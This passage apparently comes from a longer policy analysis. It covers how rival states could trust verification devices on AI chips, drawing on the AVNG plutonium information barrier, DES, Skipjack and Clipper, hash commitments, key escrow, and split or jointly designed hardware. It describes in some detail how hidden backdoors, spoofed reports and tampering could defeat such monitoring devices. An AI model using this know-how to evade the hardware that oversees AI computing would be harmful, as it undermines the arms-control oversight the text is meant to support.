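VNIIEF finished the machine in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended, and demonstrated it over three days that June. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how American visitors tried to confirm that it was genuine.

The two sides had already discussed the machine's design, the purchase of parts and the test results at many joint meetings, and the visitors recognised all the components. The machine had two computers. One read the sensors that indicated what kind of container was inside, while the other made the measurements and could receive nothing from the first.

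The machine was in a secure area, and the American visitors sat in a conference room elsewhere. Russian operators filmed the morning's work, and the Americans watched the recording in the afternoon with Russian experts beside them. To check that the film was not an old one, the Americans telephoned requests to the secure area, such as asking an operator to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they also handed over an object that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the film.

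Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report the tests in *AVNG System Demonstration*. Russian laboratories had prepared four certified plutonium samples, and American specialists had checked the measurement data for them. The minimum mass was two kilograms. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium turned all three lamps green. The team also measured two one-kilogram samples, one with too much plutonium-240, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but held no plutonium. Every measurement gave the correct pattern of lamps.

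The machine identified unclassified samples by grooves in their containers. On the third day, the operators filled in the groove on one container, and the machine treated its contents as secret and showed only the lamps. They then opened a door during a secret measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power. Each time, the machine shut down as intended.

These are good results from a limited test. The published account lists no measurement of the fourth sample, whose mass of two kilograms and ratio of 0.10 put it on both thresholds, where an error is most likely. The secure mode had only one run with plutonium, on a sample whose contents everyone knew. The demonstration also completed the contract between the laboratories, so both sides had reason to want it to succeed. Thron and colleagues describe many layers of measures that each add some confidence, and they do not claim certainty.

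Mayhew reports that the machine satisfied Russian security officials, so certification went reasonably well. Authentication only made the American visitors more confident in the machine. The IAEA would still have to authenticate it before using it.

### Why it never went into use

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. According to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to settling a model legal agreement by November 2001. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had adopted in 2000, which called for completing the initiative, and the Putin administration was less enthusiastic than its predecessor. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate but did not get it. A separate agreement in 2000, under which the United States and Russia would each dispose of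 34 tonnes of plutonium, had also drawn attention away from the initiative. In September 2002 the two governments declared the study complete. Shea wrote in a later abstract that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

Some of the disputes were partly technical and partly political. The United States wanted to submit whole weapon cores, while Russia preferred to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first, so the two sides would not have submitted comparable objects. They also had not agreed on what would make the removal of material irreversible or settled the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year.

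The unsolved technical problem was authentication. The working group stated in its final report that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, and Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled the authentication question with more time. They may be right, but the working group was judging its own six years of work, and only a year earlier Shea was still describing authentication as the hardest task. The governments abandoned the effort before the Russian machine was built, so they never had to decide whether the IAEA could trust it.

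Mayhew concludes from the timing that scientists can continue their work after the diplomats have stopped, as they did in Sarov, so that a usable method is available when governments want one.

*IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) offered the framework to any nuclear-armed state willing to finish the details, but no state is known to have taken it up. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that by April 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had expired without a replacement.

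### Reviewers for AI chips

A review of the American AI device would need experts in advanced chips, and few of them live in countries that China would consider neutral. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. China claims Taiwan as its territory. Much of the remaining expertise is in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. All three are American allies, and Japan and the Netherlands have joined American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

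The UN board, a group of independent scientists, wants multilateral audits of hardware and software to build confidence that neither contains backdoors. It also considers verification hardware especially attractive where it is hard to find a third-party auditor whom everyone trusts. Classification undermines this advantage, because China may not need a trusted auditor if it can examine the hardware itself, but it does need one if the design is secret.

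Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, make the fullest case for neutral authorities. They trace how an attacker could interfere with a chip at each stage from design to manufacture, and find that no single countermeasure protects it well enough. They therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing would help overcome the chip industry's opacity.

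Focusing on the most critical chips would ease the shortage of neutral experts. Many laboratories that could not examine a whole accelerator could still examine the simpler add-on devices that Baker and colleagues discuss. The two governments could also rent a neutral country's building and staff it with their own specialists. But reassuring a government about its classified designs is harder than reassuring a company about its trade secrets. A company can sue an auditor who leaks and collect damages, while a government has to replace its devices if their anti-tamper design leaks.

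The main American objection to any review is that a competent reviewer would learn how to defeat the device, and every intelligence service interested in the subject would want to talk to them. The Trilateral Initiative avoided this problem because its inspectors never learned the secrets. The United States could divide the design among several reviewers, but they might then miss a backdoor made of two parts that each look harmless alone. It could also require security clearances and years of travel restrictions, but reviewers who depend on the American government for their clearance look more like the captured panel in the calculation.

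It would be better to give the reviewers fewer secrets. They need the firmware and the chip logic to look for hidden functions, but they can do most of that work without the exact alarm thresholds. They will also discover new faults. The governments could agree that the reviewers report each new fault to the designers at once, tell China only that they have found one, and confirm the repair by a fixed date. Faults that endanger the host would be an exception, as in the disclosure schedule.

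Updates are a more persistent problem, since a clean report covers only the version that the reviewers saw. If each review took eighteen months, as the parties to the Trilateral Initiative feared, and the device needed new firmware every three months, the designers would release six versions before the reviewers finished the first. A standing panel could move faster by examining only the changes, but even small changes can do harm, and the panel would be under pressure to approve urgent repairs it had barely read.

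The device could enforce the review by refusing any update without digital signatures from both the designer state and the panel. In 1998, MacArthur and colleagues similarly proposed that logging in to an inspection system should require two people, one from the host and one from the inspectors, each with a password or key. The reviewers would have to very carefully check the part of the chip that tests the signatures, because anyone who could bypass it could install whatever they liked. The designers could also follow the AVNG and put most of the software in memory that nobody can rewrite. The panel would then have much less to review, but a serious fault might mean replacing the hardware.

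Re-examining devices already in use would be harder still. MacArthur and colleagues warned that once equipment has been exposed to classified material, the host may treat it as classified even after the material is gone, and keep outsiders away from it. China could treat an AI device that had spent a year beside a Chinese military model the same way, and would be reluctant to let the panel take it to a laboratory. The panel could examine spares instead, if both governments had kept them under joint seal since delivery. For devices in American data centres, the United States would be the reluctant party, and China would have to rely on a panel that could inspect every part of the device except the units producing the figures.

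## Declassifying the design later

The United States could also keep the design secret for some years and then publish it. China would have to install the device, or rely on the American figures, before seeing the design. But Chinese engineers could eventually check what the Americans had told them, without trusting a panel.

### The uses of a late release

Many more people can look for faults in a published design than in a secret one. A panel might have a few months to review the design, whereas university laboratories in dozens of countries could study the published firmware for as long as they liked. China could also check what it had been told earlier. If the Americans had said that a sensor measured only temperature, the circuit diagram should show whether that was true.

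The prospect of release may also deter cheating. An American official considering a backdoor would have to expect Chinese engineers to read the design one day, and foreign customers of American technology to hear about the backdoor. The deterrent is weaker if the backdoor looks like an ordinary programming mistake, because the government can then deny that it was deliberate. It is also weaker for officials who will have retired by the release date.

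Publishing the design later does not protect China in the meantime. Suppose the device leaked the encryption key of a Chinese military model in its second year, and the design, published in the tenth, revealed how. China would then know whom to blame, but it could not undo the leak. Or suppose the counters in American data centres had been understating how much computing was done there. By the time the published design revealed this, the United States would already have trained the models it wanted to hide.

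The two governments also want different release dates. The United States would rather wait until the last device is retired, because publishing the positions of the tamper sensors while devices are still in use would help an owner who wanted to cheat. China wants the design earlier, while it can still remove a bad device.

### Secrecy periods and the life of a chip

Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official who classifies information has to name a date or event that will end the secrecy. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of classification*, which still applied the order in August 2026, directs officials to look first for a date or event less than ten years away. If they cannot find one, they ordinarily choose ten years but can choose up to 25.

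Classified records of permanent historical value normally become public automatically at 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them. The exemptions include information that would impair American cryptologic systems or reveal current vulnerabilities in systems related to national security. Either exemption could easily cover a verification device.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. This is a rough measure of a chip's useful life, although owners may keep chips longer for lighter work. The table divides each secrecy period by that estimate.

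| Secrecy period | When it applies | Length in chip lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Officials cannot find an earlier date or event | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| 25 years | Officials decide that the information will stay sensitive for longer | 6.4 to 9.3 |
| 50 years | An agency exempts the record at 25 years, for example to protect cryptologic systems | 12.8 to 18.5 |
| 75 years | The record identifies a human source or reveals key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, or the case is extraordinary | 19.2 to 27.8 |

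The classification period starts when an official classifies the design, before anyone has built the device. If it then takes one to four years to add the device to new chips, as Petrie and Aarne also estimate, the first of those chips will stop being used for frontier work 3.7 to 7.9 years after classification. Declassifying the design after ten years would be at least two years too late to protect the chips' owners.

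Officials could instead name an event, such as when the last device is removed from service, which would suit the United States better than a fixed number of years. But the order also lets them extend the secrecy up to 25 years without China's consent if the information still meets the standards for classification. China could not apply to the NSA for an earlier release either. The order allows people to request a review of classified documents, but it excludes requests from foreign governments to intelligence agencies.

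A later president could also replace the order. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's argument for reform, notes that executive orders govern almost the entire classification system. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a 1954 law covers. The institute also complains that National Archives releases stall for decades while agencies refer files to one another. If several agencies had contributed to a verification device, each might want to review the file before its release. China would therefore want the release date in the agreement itself, because changing it would then at least be a visible breach.

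### Committing to a design with a hash

A late release is worth little if the United States can edit the file first. A government that had hidden a backdoor could delete it from the documents, publish the cleaned version and claim it had been honest. A cryptographic hash prevents this. It is a short number, computed by a procedure called a hash function, that reviewers could use as a fingerprint of the firmware. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same number. One common standard, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters.

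The commitment would work as follows:

1. American officials put the complete design into one file, including the chip layout, the firmware, the compilers and the design rationale. They add a long random number.
2. They compute the hash of the file and publish it before the first device goes into service. The file stays secret.
3. They publish a new hash before each firmware update.
4. On the agreed date they release the file, including the random number.
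5. Anyone can compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the published one.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose officials committed separately to a page of alarm thresholds, and only a million combinations were plausible. Without the random number, Chinese engineers could hash every combination in a few seconds and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number creates far too many possibilities for them to try.

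To swap files later, the Americans would need two files with the same hash, one with the backdoor and one without. They would write both files, so they could keep changing harmless details in each until a pair matched, but that would take about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, they would need about ten trillion years. China might object that the NSA designed SHA-256. The two governments could then publish a second hash made with SM3, a Chinese standard, and a cheater would have to find one pair of files that matched under both.

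A matching hash proves only that the released file is the one the Americans committed to. They could have committed to a harmless file and built the chips from a different one, which would be much easier than finding a second file with the same hash. Nor does the match prove that the released file is harmless. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that outsiders may not easily spot a subtle backdoor in a finished design. They expect backdoors to be even harder to spot in physical defences, whose design is a much less established science than cryptography.

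China could reduce the first problem by keeping some of the devices when it retires the rest. The United States cannot alter chips in a Chinese warehouse, so Chinese laboratories could image them after the release and compare them with the published layout. They could also compile the published firmware and compare its fingerprint with the one the devices reported during use. For devices in American data centres, China would need samples that both governments had kept under joint seal since installation. The comparison would take as much work as it would have at the start, but the laboratories would have more time.

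### DES and its design criteria

In the 1990s, secrets about two widely discussed American ciphers came out years after the government had adopted or announced the ciphers. A designer at IBM published one set, and the government released the other. The cases show how much a late release can settle, although nobody had made a hash commitment in either case and the ciphers' intended users were mostly American companies and agencies, not a rival state.

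The first is DES, the Data Encryption Standard, which had a public algorithm but an undisclosed design rationale. IBM developed DES around 1974, and the National Bureau of Standards adopted it in 1977 for unclassified government data. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, "indirectly assisted" with the substitution tables, and certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm had no statistical or mathematical weakness.

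Suspicion centred on the tables, called S-boxes. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round eight tables replace six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear and easy to analyse, so its security depends on the tables, which would also be a good place to hide a weakness. Critics could read every entry but did not know why the designers had chosen it. At a workshop in September 1977, participants complained that IBM would not share all of its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the algorithm and had asked the company not to discuss it publicly.

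Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* quotes an outside analysis, the Lexar report, that found some structures in DES that had "undoubtedly" been put there to strengthen it and others that appeared to weaken it. The report also warned that people easily see structure in random data. The NSA revealed several of the design criteria at the 1977 workshop, but suspicion persisted. The next year the Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. However, it published only a summary of a classified study, so critics had to take the committee's word too.

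In 1994 a member of the IBM team published the criteria. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that by 1974 the team already knew about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and predicts how the difference will change from round to round. The cipher combines both messages with the same secret key bits, so the key drops out of the difference:

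(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are matching pieces of the two messages, k is the piece of key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The attacker still has to guess how the tables will change the difference, so the designers chose tables that made this hard to predict. Any difference between two inputs to a table can arise from 32 pairs of inputs, and at most eight of those pairs may produce the same output difference.

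A further criterion dealt with the attacker's most promising pattern, which repeats every two rounds. The designers reduced its chance of surviving each repetition to 35 in 8,192. The attack has to follow the pattern through 12 rounds, which means six repetitions:

(35 / 8,192)^6 ≈ 1 / (1.6 × 10^14)

The attacker therefore needs a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt about 160 trillion pieces of text he chooses. This agrees with an estimate by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academic cryptographers who found the attack independently. Coppersmith says the criteria stayed secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

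Coppersmith had helped design the tables and wanted to clear them of suspicion. But readers did not have to trust him, because they could check the public tables against the eight criteria he gave. De Meyer and Vaudenay later worked from these criteria in *DES S-box Generator*. Coppersmith also admitted that, as far as he could remember, the team had not used the criterion that would have most strengthened the tables against linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack that needs less text.

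The release vindicated the tables, but outsiders had already produced much of the evidence. Biham and Shamir had published the attack and measured how well DES resisted it, which also removed the main reason for secrecy. The release probably had little effect on the use of DES. Banks and government agencies had been using it for years without a full explanation of its design, and by 1994 the more serious complaint was about the short key, whose length was public in the standard. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

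The release also didn't end the speculation. Three decades later, Aarne and Petrie still mention DES as a standard that the NSA may have deliberately weakened. Suspicion of their other example, Dual_EC_DRBG, grew after publication because mathematicians could examine its unexplained constants.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

Skipjack, an encryption algorithm, is a closer parallel to a verification device. It was secret, and it came in tamper-resistant chips that gave a government some access to what their owners were doing. In April 1993 President Clinton announced the scheme, soon known as Clipper after its chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and other messages but let the police read them with legal authority.

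At the start of each conversation, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field. It contained the conversation's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip. Two escrow agents each held one component of the chip's unique key. An official with a court order could collect both components, reconstruct the unique key and decrypt the conversation's key.

The NSA kept the algorithm secret for two reasons, according to the *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Anyone who knew the algorithm could build a compatible device without the police access, and might also discover design techniques that the agency used to protect classified information.

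To reassure the public, the government invited eleven outside experts to examine the algorithm, on condition that they obtained security clearances and did not reveal how it worked. Six declined, and the other five came from Sandia, Georgetown University and three companies. One of them, Walter Tuchman, had been on the IBM team that designed DES, and another was working on AT&T's telephone encryption device, which used the chip.

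The panel had broad access but little time, first meeting on 21 June 1993 and issuing its report on 28 July. Skipjack's designer gave the reviewers a complete description, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The reviewers proposed their own tests and ran them on an NSA supercomputer with help from agency staff. They looked for weak keys, unwanted symmetries and vulnerability to differential cryptanalysis, and found none. One reviewer already knew some of the NSA's classified algorithms and compared Skipjack with them.

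Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on the NSA's own evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. Much of their confidence depended on what the agency said about its own efforts. They concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack and that the cipher would stay strong even if its details became known.

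The panel also estimated how long Skipjack would withstand an attacker who tried every key. Its keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of DES, so there were 2^24 times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993 after

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

The reviewers left the key-escrow system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in that system. A chip would accept any access field with a correct 16-bit checksum, a short number meant to show that the field was genuine. A user could try random fields on his own device until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts, or less than an hour. The conversation would then have Skipjack's full protection, but the police could not recover the key.

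Matt Blaze bypassed the Clipper chip's key escrow without knowing its secret algorithm, by generating fake escrow data that passed the receiving chip's check. An AI verification device with a sound cipher could fail in the same way if its owner learned to send reports that passed the checks but had nothing to do with the AI chip's work.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998 so that companies could build compatible products in software, and the algorithm appeared on a government website on 24 June. By 2 July, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had broken a version that left out 3 of the cipher's 320 XOR operations (the bit-by-bit comparison described above). Their attack, described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), needed only 512 chosen messages and about a million steps.

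The complete cipher held up better. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on all 32. The panel's verdict therefore still stands, although its report did not indicate that the margin was a single round, or about 3%.

The altered version also shows that a cipher's security depends on building exactly what the designers published. By leaving out three small operations, a factory could turn a strong cipher into one that an ordinary computer could break. If China had only a hash and a released file, it could confirm that the design was strong but not that its own chips matched it.

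Releasing the algorithm did not rescue Clipper, which had few buyers outside the government and had already failed commercially by 1998. It had been known since the first announcement that the government would have access to the keys. This was the main objection to Clipper, and proof that the algorithm was sound did not answer it. Similarly, if China objected to a device because it could disable accelerators, publishing a sound design ten years later would not help much.

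### Satellites, CORONA and nuclear records

The best-known declassifications in arms control concern satellites. From 1960 the United States photographed Soviet missile sites from space, at first through a secret programme called CORONA. The 1972 arms agreements relied on such satellites but referred to them only as "national technical means of verification", and the United States did not officially admit to taking the pictures.

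In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October 1978, President Carter acknowledged that the United States had reconnaissance satellites, but he did not release their designs. His government was negotiating SALT II and would need the Senate's consent to the treaty, so he had reason to persuade Americans that the United States could detect Soviet violations. Moscow did not need persuading, because it had long known about the American satellites and had its own.

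In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 photographs that CORONA and two related US spy satellite programmes had taken between 1960 and 1972. Even the newest photographs were more than 22 years old by then, and the release mainly served historians and environmental scientists.

The US government also released a lot of nuclear information in this period. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced, along with figures on its plutonium. She was speaking chiefly to Americans, who were also learning about government radiation experiments on people. But more openness could encourage other nuclear-armed states to publish their own figures.

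None of these releases was part of a bargain in which a rival accepted a secret device. Under the 1972 agreements, each side only had to refrain from interfering with the other's satellites and from deliberately hiding things from them. The Soviet Union never had to install an American satellite, certify it or believe its pictures. A verification device in a Chinese data centre needs much more cooperation from its host.

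The test-ban protocol and START I both let the host state examine a rival's equipment before anyone used it on the host's territory. Neither treaty required the host to accept a device in exchange for a promise to publish the design later. Some less familiar agreement may have done so, but these precedents favour early disclosure.

### Making the promise credible

An agreement could still give China some protection against a broken promise, for example by requiring the United States to release the design in stages. The United States would compute a separate hash for each part and publish all the hashes at deployment, so that China could check each part when it was released. It might release the chip logic after one year, the firmware after two, and the positions of the tamper sensors when the last device was retired. China would soon find out whether the United States was keeping to the schedule.

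A dishonest designer would release the harmless parts on time and leave the part with the backdoor until last. China should therefore ask for the firmware and chip logic early, because a hidden function is most likely to be there. It can wait longer for the positions of the sensors in its own devices. The Americans would worry that each release exposed the next generation, because engineers tend to reuse designs. Unless they changed the tamper protection regularly, they would keep looking for reasons to delay.

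Escrow would put the release beyond Washington's control. The United States would give China an encrypted copy of the design at deployment and divide the key between two other states, say Switzerland and Brazil. If the key is a number S, the Americans choose a random number a, give S + a to Switzerland, and give S + 2a to Brazil. On the release date the two states send their numbers to Beijing, which doubles the Swiss number and subtracts the Brazilian one:

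2(S + a) − (S + 2a) = S

With S = 7 and a = 5, Switzerland holds 12 and Brazil holds 17. Together they can recover the key by calculating 2 × 12 − 17 = 7, but neither can work it out alone. A real system would do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. Clipper's designers also divided each chip's key between two agents.

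The same arrangement might alarm the Americans, because the custodians could release the key while the devices were still in use, either under Chinese pressure or after a theft. But if either custodian refused to cooperate, the file would stay closed. With five custodians, any three of whom could open the file, no single state could leak the design or block its release. China would also want to know that the encrypted file contained the real design and not random data. A review panel could watch the Americans encrypt the design and confirm that the file's hash matched the one they had published.

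China could also ask for the right to remove the device if the release was late. The right should apply whatever the reason for the delay, since a government hiding a backdoor would also cite national security. A flexHEG enclosure destroys the accelerator when somebody breaks in, so a Chinese operator who removed the device would also lose the chip unless the designers had provided a safe way to take it out. For devices in American data centres, the right would only let China stop relying on the figures, which it could do anyway. If the release was not due for ten years, China might have scrapped the devices before it could use the right.

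It would be better to tie each release to a later installation. Suppose that a new generation of chips arrives every three years. China installs the first in year 0 and the second in year 3, but has to install the third in year 6 only if the United States has published the complete design of the first. By then most first-generation chips would no longer be used for frontier work, so the United States would lose relatively little by publishing their design and a great deal if China refused to install the third generation. From year 6 onwards, China would have a new design to examine every three years. Until then, it would still have to run the first two generations without having seen either design, and a single bad device in that time could do the damage it feared.

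## Designs that need less trust between the parties

Disclosure, outside review and later release are ways to reassure China about a device that the United States has designed alone. The two countries could instead design the device together, each supply some parts, or arrange the equipment so that a compromised part could do little damage. China would then need to take less on trust, but the United States could not always keep its secrets.

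### Designing the device together

The best-documented attempt at joint design is the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007 and studied how inspectors could verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons (Britain) and a state without them (Norway) had tried to do this kind of research together. The British participants included the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes the country's warheads. Four Norwegian laboratories took part, and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London, observed.

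*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first exercises, which followed an invented treaty. "Torland", a nuclear-armed state, wanted to dismantle its last ten bombs and invited "Luvania", which had none, to verify the dismantling of one. The two governments swapped their real roles, with Norway playing Torland and Britain playing Luvania. This kept British weapon secrets out of the exercise and let each side see the problem from the other's position. The Norwegians set up a mock weapons laboratory and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The British inspectors toured it in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow the mock bomb through several days of dismantling.

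The United Kingdom and Norway used an information barrier that they had designed jointly. The Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compared them with the declared material, lit a green or red lamp and deleted the data. The unit consisted of modules made from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, they could potentially examine every module except the data processor, where a hidden function would be most useful to a cheat.

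The inspectors used the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the declared material. They concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. But they could not establish that it had originally been a bomb, which is known as the initialization problem. They also did not authenticate the equipment. The host supplied everything they used in the high-security area, and the exercise assumed that both sides had already approved it. The exercise therefore showed how inspectors might use a device that both sides accept, but it did not show how a suspicious state would come to accept it.

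In December 2010 the two countries took their real roles, Norway as inspector and the United Kingdom as host, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site in Britain. According to their joint report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British would not hand over building plans or discuss how the weapon containers were made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether a seal or a radiation detector would work on the containers, or whether the host could "spoof" a measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. The instrument had no secret parts, but secrecy about the containers and the building still made it hard to rely on its results.

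One lesson the two governments drew was that states should ask why each piece of information is classified. Some classified information, such as details of a building's physical protection, could help inspectors, and the host could change its security arrangements to compensate for disclosing it. States might share such information with each other but not with the public. The United States could likewise show China some details of a verification device without publishing them.

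Meanwhile, the engineers adapted the information barrier to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in real plutonium was above an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 they tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. They then made the method more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. People can read Ada fairly easily, but it needs a compiler, while assembly code is much closer to the machine's own instructions.

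By 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom could estimate the instrument's error rates in a laboratory but were still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in a real inspection. They call it a research tool and expect it would be difficult to use in practice. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, noted that researchers had not explored many of the possible approaches. The two countries had worked without secrets, so others could build on the results. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, studied the published algorithm, and Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the method on used reactor fuel.

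Both sides can understand jointly designed equipment more easily than equipment built by one side. When American visitors tried to authenticate the Russian-built machine at Sarov, they had to watch films of someone else operating it. The British and Norwegian teams had agreed on their design and each built a prototype, so they knew what the parts were for and did not need a design rationale written afterwards. But neither designer can keep anything inside a jointly designed device secret from the other. The United States could protect only what it kept out of the project, such as its intelligence assessments and its military anti-tamper methods.

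Britain and Norway are NATO allies. The inspectors in 2009 described their hosts' cooperation as exemplary, but that is not evidence about the equipment. The two countries distinguish trust, which is an expectation about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. They warn that inspectors who become familiar with their hosts may confuse the two. American and Chinese engineers would start with much less goodwill, and each team would worry about what the other was learning from the work.

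### Splitting the hardware from the firmware

Rivals who can't design a whole device together could each supply the part they most need to trust. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for inspecting warheads. The instrument has a "red" side that processes the secret measurement and a "black" side that communicates the result, a separation that a project called TRIS introduced more than twenty years ago. In the 2024 design, the inspected party supplies the red hardware and the inspecting party supplies its firmware. Each party also supplies its own black side, so both can read the result on their own equipment.

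The inspected party knows that hardware it built itself contains no foreign radio transmitter, and the inspecting party knows what calculation its own firmware should perform.

In a Chinese data centre, China would supply the processor and the United States the firmware. If the device sent only a yes or no each month, and nothing else about the message could vary, dishonest firmware could leak at most one bit a month. A 256-bit encryption key would take

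256 / 12 ≈ 21 years

to leak. China also knows what its own data centre did, so it would notice when the firmware gave a wrong answer. Limiting the output therefore protects China fairly well even if it never reads the firmware.

The United States would have more to worry about, because a Chinese processor could run the firmware correctly during tests and later replace every "no" with a "yes". The firmware could include surprise calculations whose answers the Americans already knew, but the processor could do those correctly too and change only the final result. So American inspectors would still have to examine samples of the hardware.

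This arrangement would preserve little secrecy. China could design the processor to copy any program that ran on it, so the United States should expect China to learn what the firmware contains. In American data centres, Chinese firmware would run on American hardware. The United States could classify that hardware only if China agreed not to examine it. China would then again have no protection against a hidden switch. The proposal was still a design concept in 2024, and no state is known to have adopted it.

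### Making rival processors agree

Aarne and Petrie consider three ways for an international body to produce a flexHEG design that rivals could accept: it could review an existing design, organise a new one, or combine parts from rival blocs.

Reviewing an existing design would probably be the fastest option, but commercial security chips are poor candidates because their makers design them with less dangerous attackers in mind and rush to release new products. Open-source components are more promising, such as seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. Reviewers could ask for a detailed reason for each design choice, as the ISO delegates did with Simon and Speck.

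The most suspicious states might still insist on a new joint design. Aarne and Petrie think this could be particularly necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because existing enclosures may be too weak for such a sensitive agreement. Both a thorough review and a joint design would leave little room for classified parts.

A verification device could combine processors from rival blocs. An American processor and a Chinese one would follow the same specification and read the same traffic, and the device would send a report only if their outputs matched. Each country could keep its processor's internal design secret, since the other would need to know only what the processor was supposed to output. Other countries could also trust the device if they thought the two blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an example, that the duplication might raise the cost of the security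 measures from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

Suppose that a device in a Chinese data centre measures a training run. The American processor counts 1,000 units of computing and the Chinese one counts 900. China may be hiding 100 units, the United States may be inventing them, or one of the processors may have a fault. The device can't tell which, so what happens next depends on the agreed rule:

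- If the device locks the accelerator, a dishonest American processor can shut down Chinese chips by miscounting.
- If the device only withholds the report, a dishonest Chinese processor can suppress any report that would reveal a violation.

Either country can block a true report, but neither can release a false one alone. If a report is blocked, the two sides could settle the dispute by replaying saved traffic on spare processors while both watch. Because the specification determines the right count, they could see which processor produced the wrong one.

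Such designs would need an easy way to handle honest errors. If 100,000 devices each report once an hour, their 200,000 processors produce about 1.75 billion results a year. With one error in a million results, there would be about 1,750 disagreements a year, or nearly five a day. With one error in a billion, there would be fewer than two a year. A device would probably have to repeat a calculation before it locked anything.

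Both sides still have to trust the unit that compares the two outputs. If the United States built it, a secret trigger might make it pass on the American processor's output whatever the Chinese processor sent. Comparing two numbers takes very little circuitry, so both countries could plausibly inspect the whole unit. But they would also have to prevent tampering after the inspection. A Chinese engineer who got inside the device could disconnect the American processor and wire the Chinese one to both inputs, so the outputs would always match.

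For this reason, Aarne and Petrie say the design still needs an enclosure that both sides trust. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. A Chinese intruder might know how to open the Chinese layer but would still have to defeat the American one. Both sides would have to watch the assembly, because either could tamper with the contents before closing its own layer.

Each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, so each would have good reason to make them strong. The United States could try to keep the positions of its tamper sensors secret, but China could open some units to look for them. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend the same swap for the processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

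### Separate computers and a shared glass fibre

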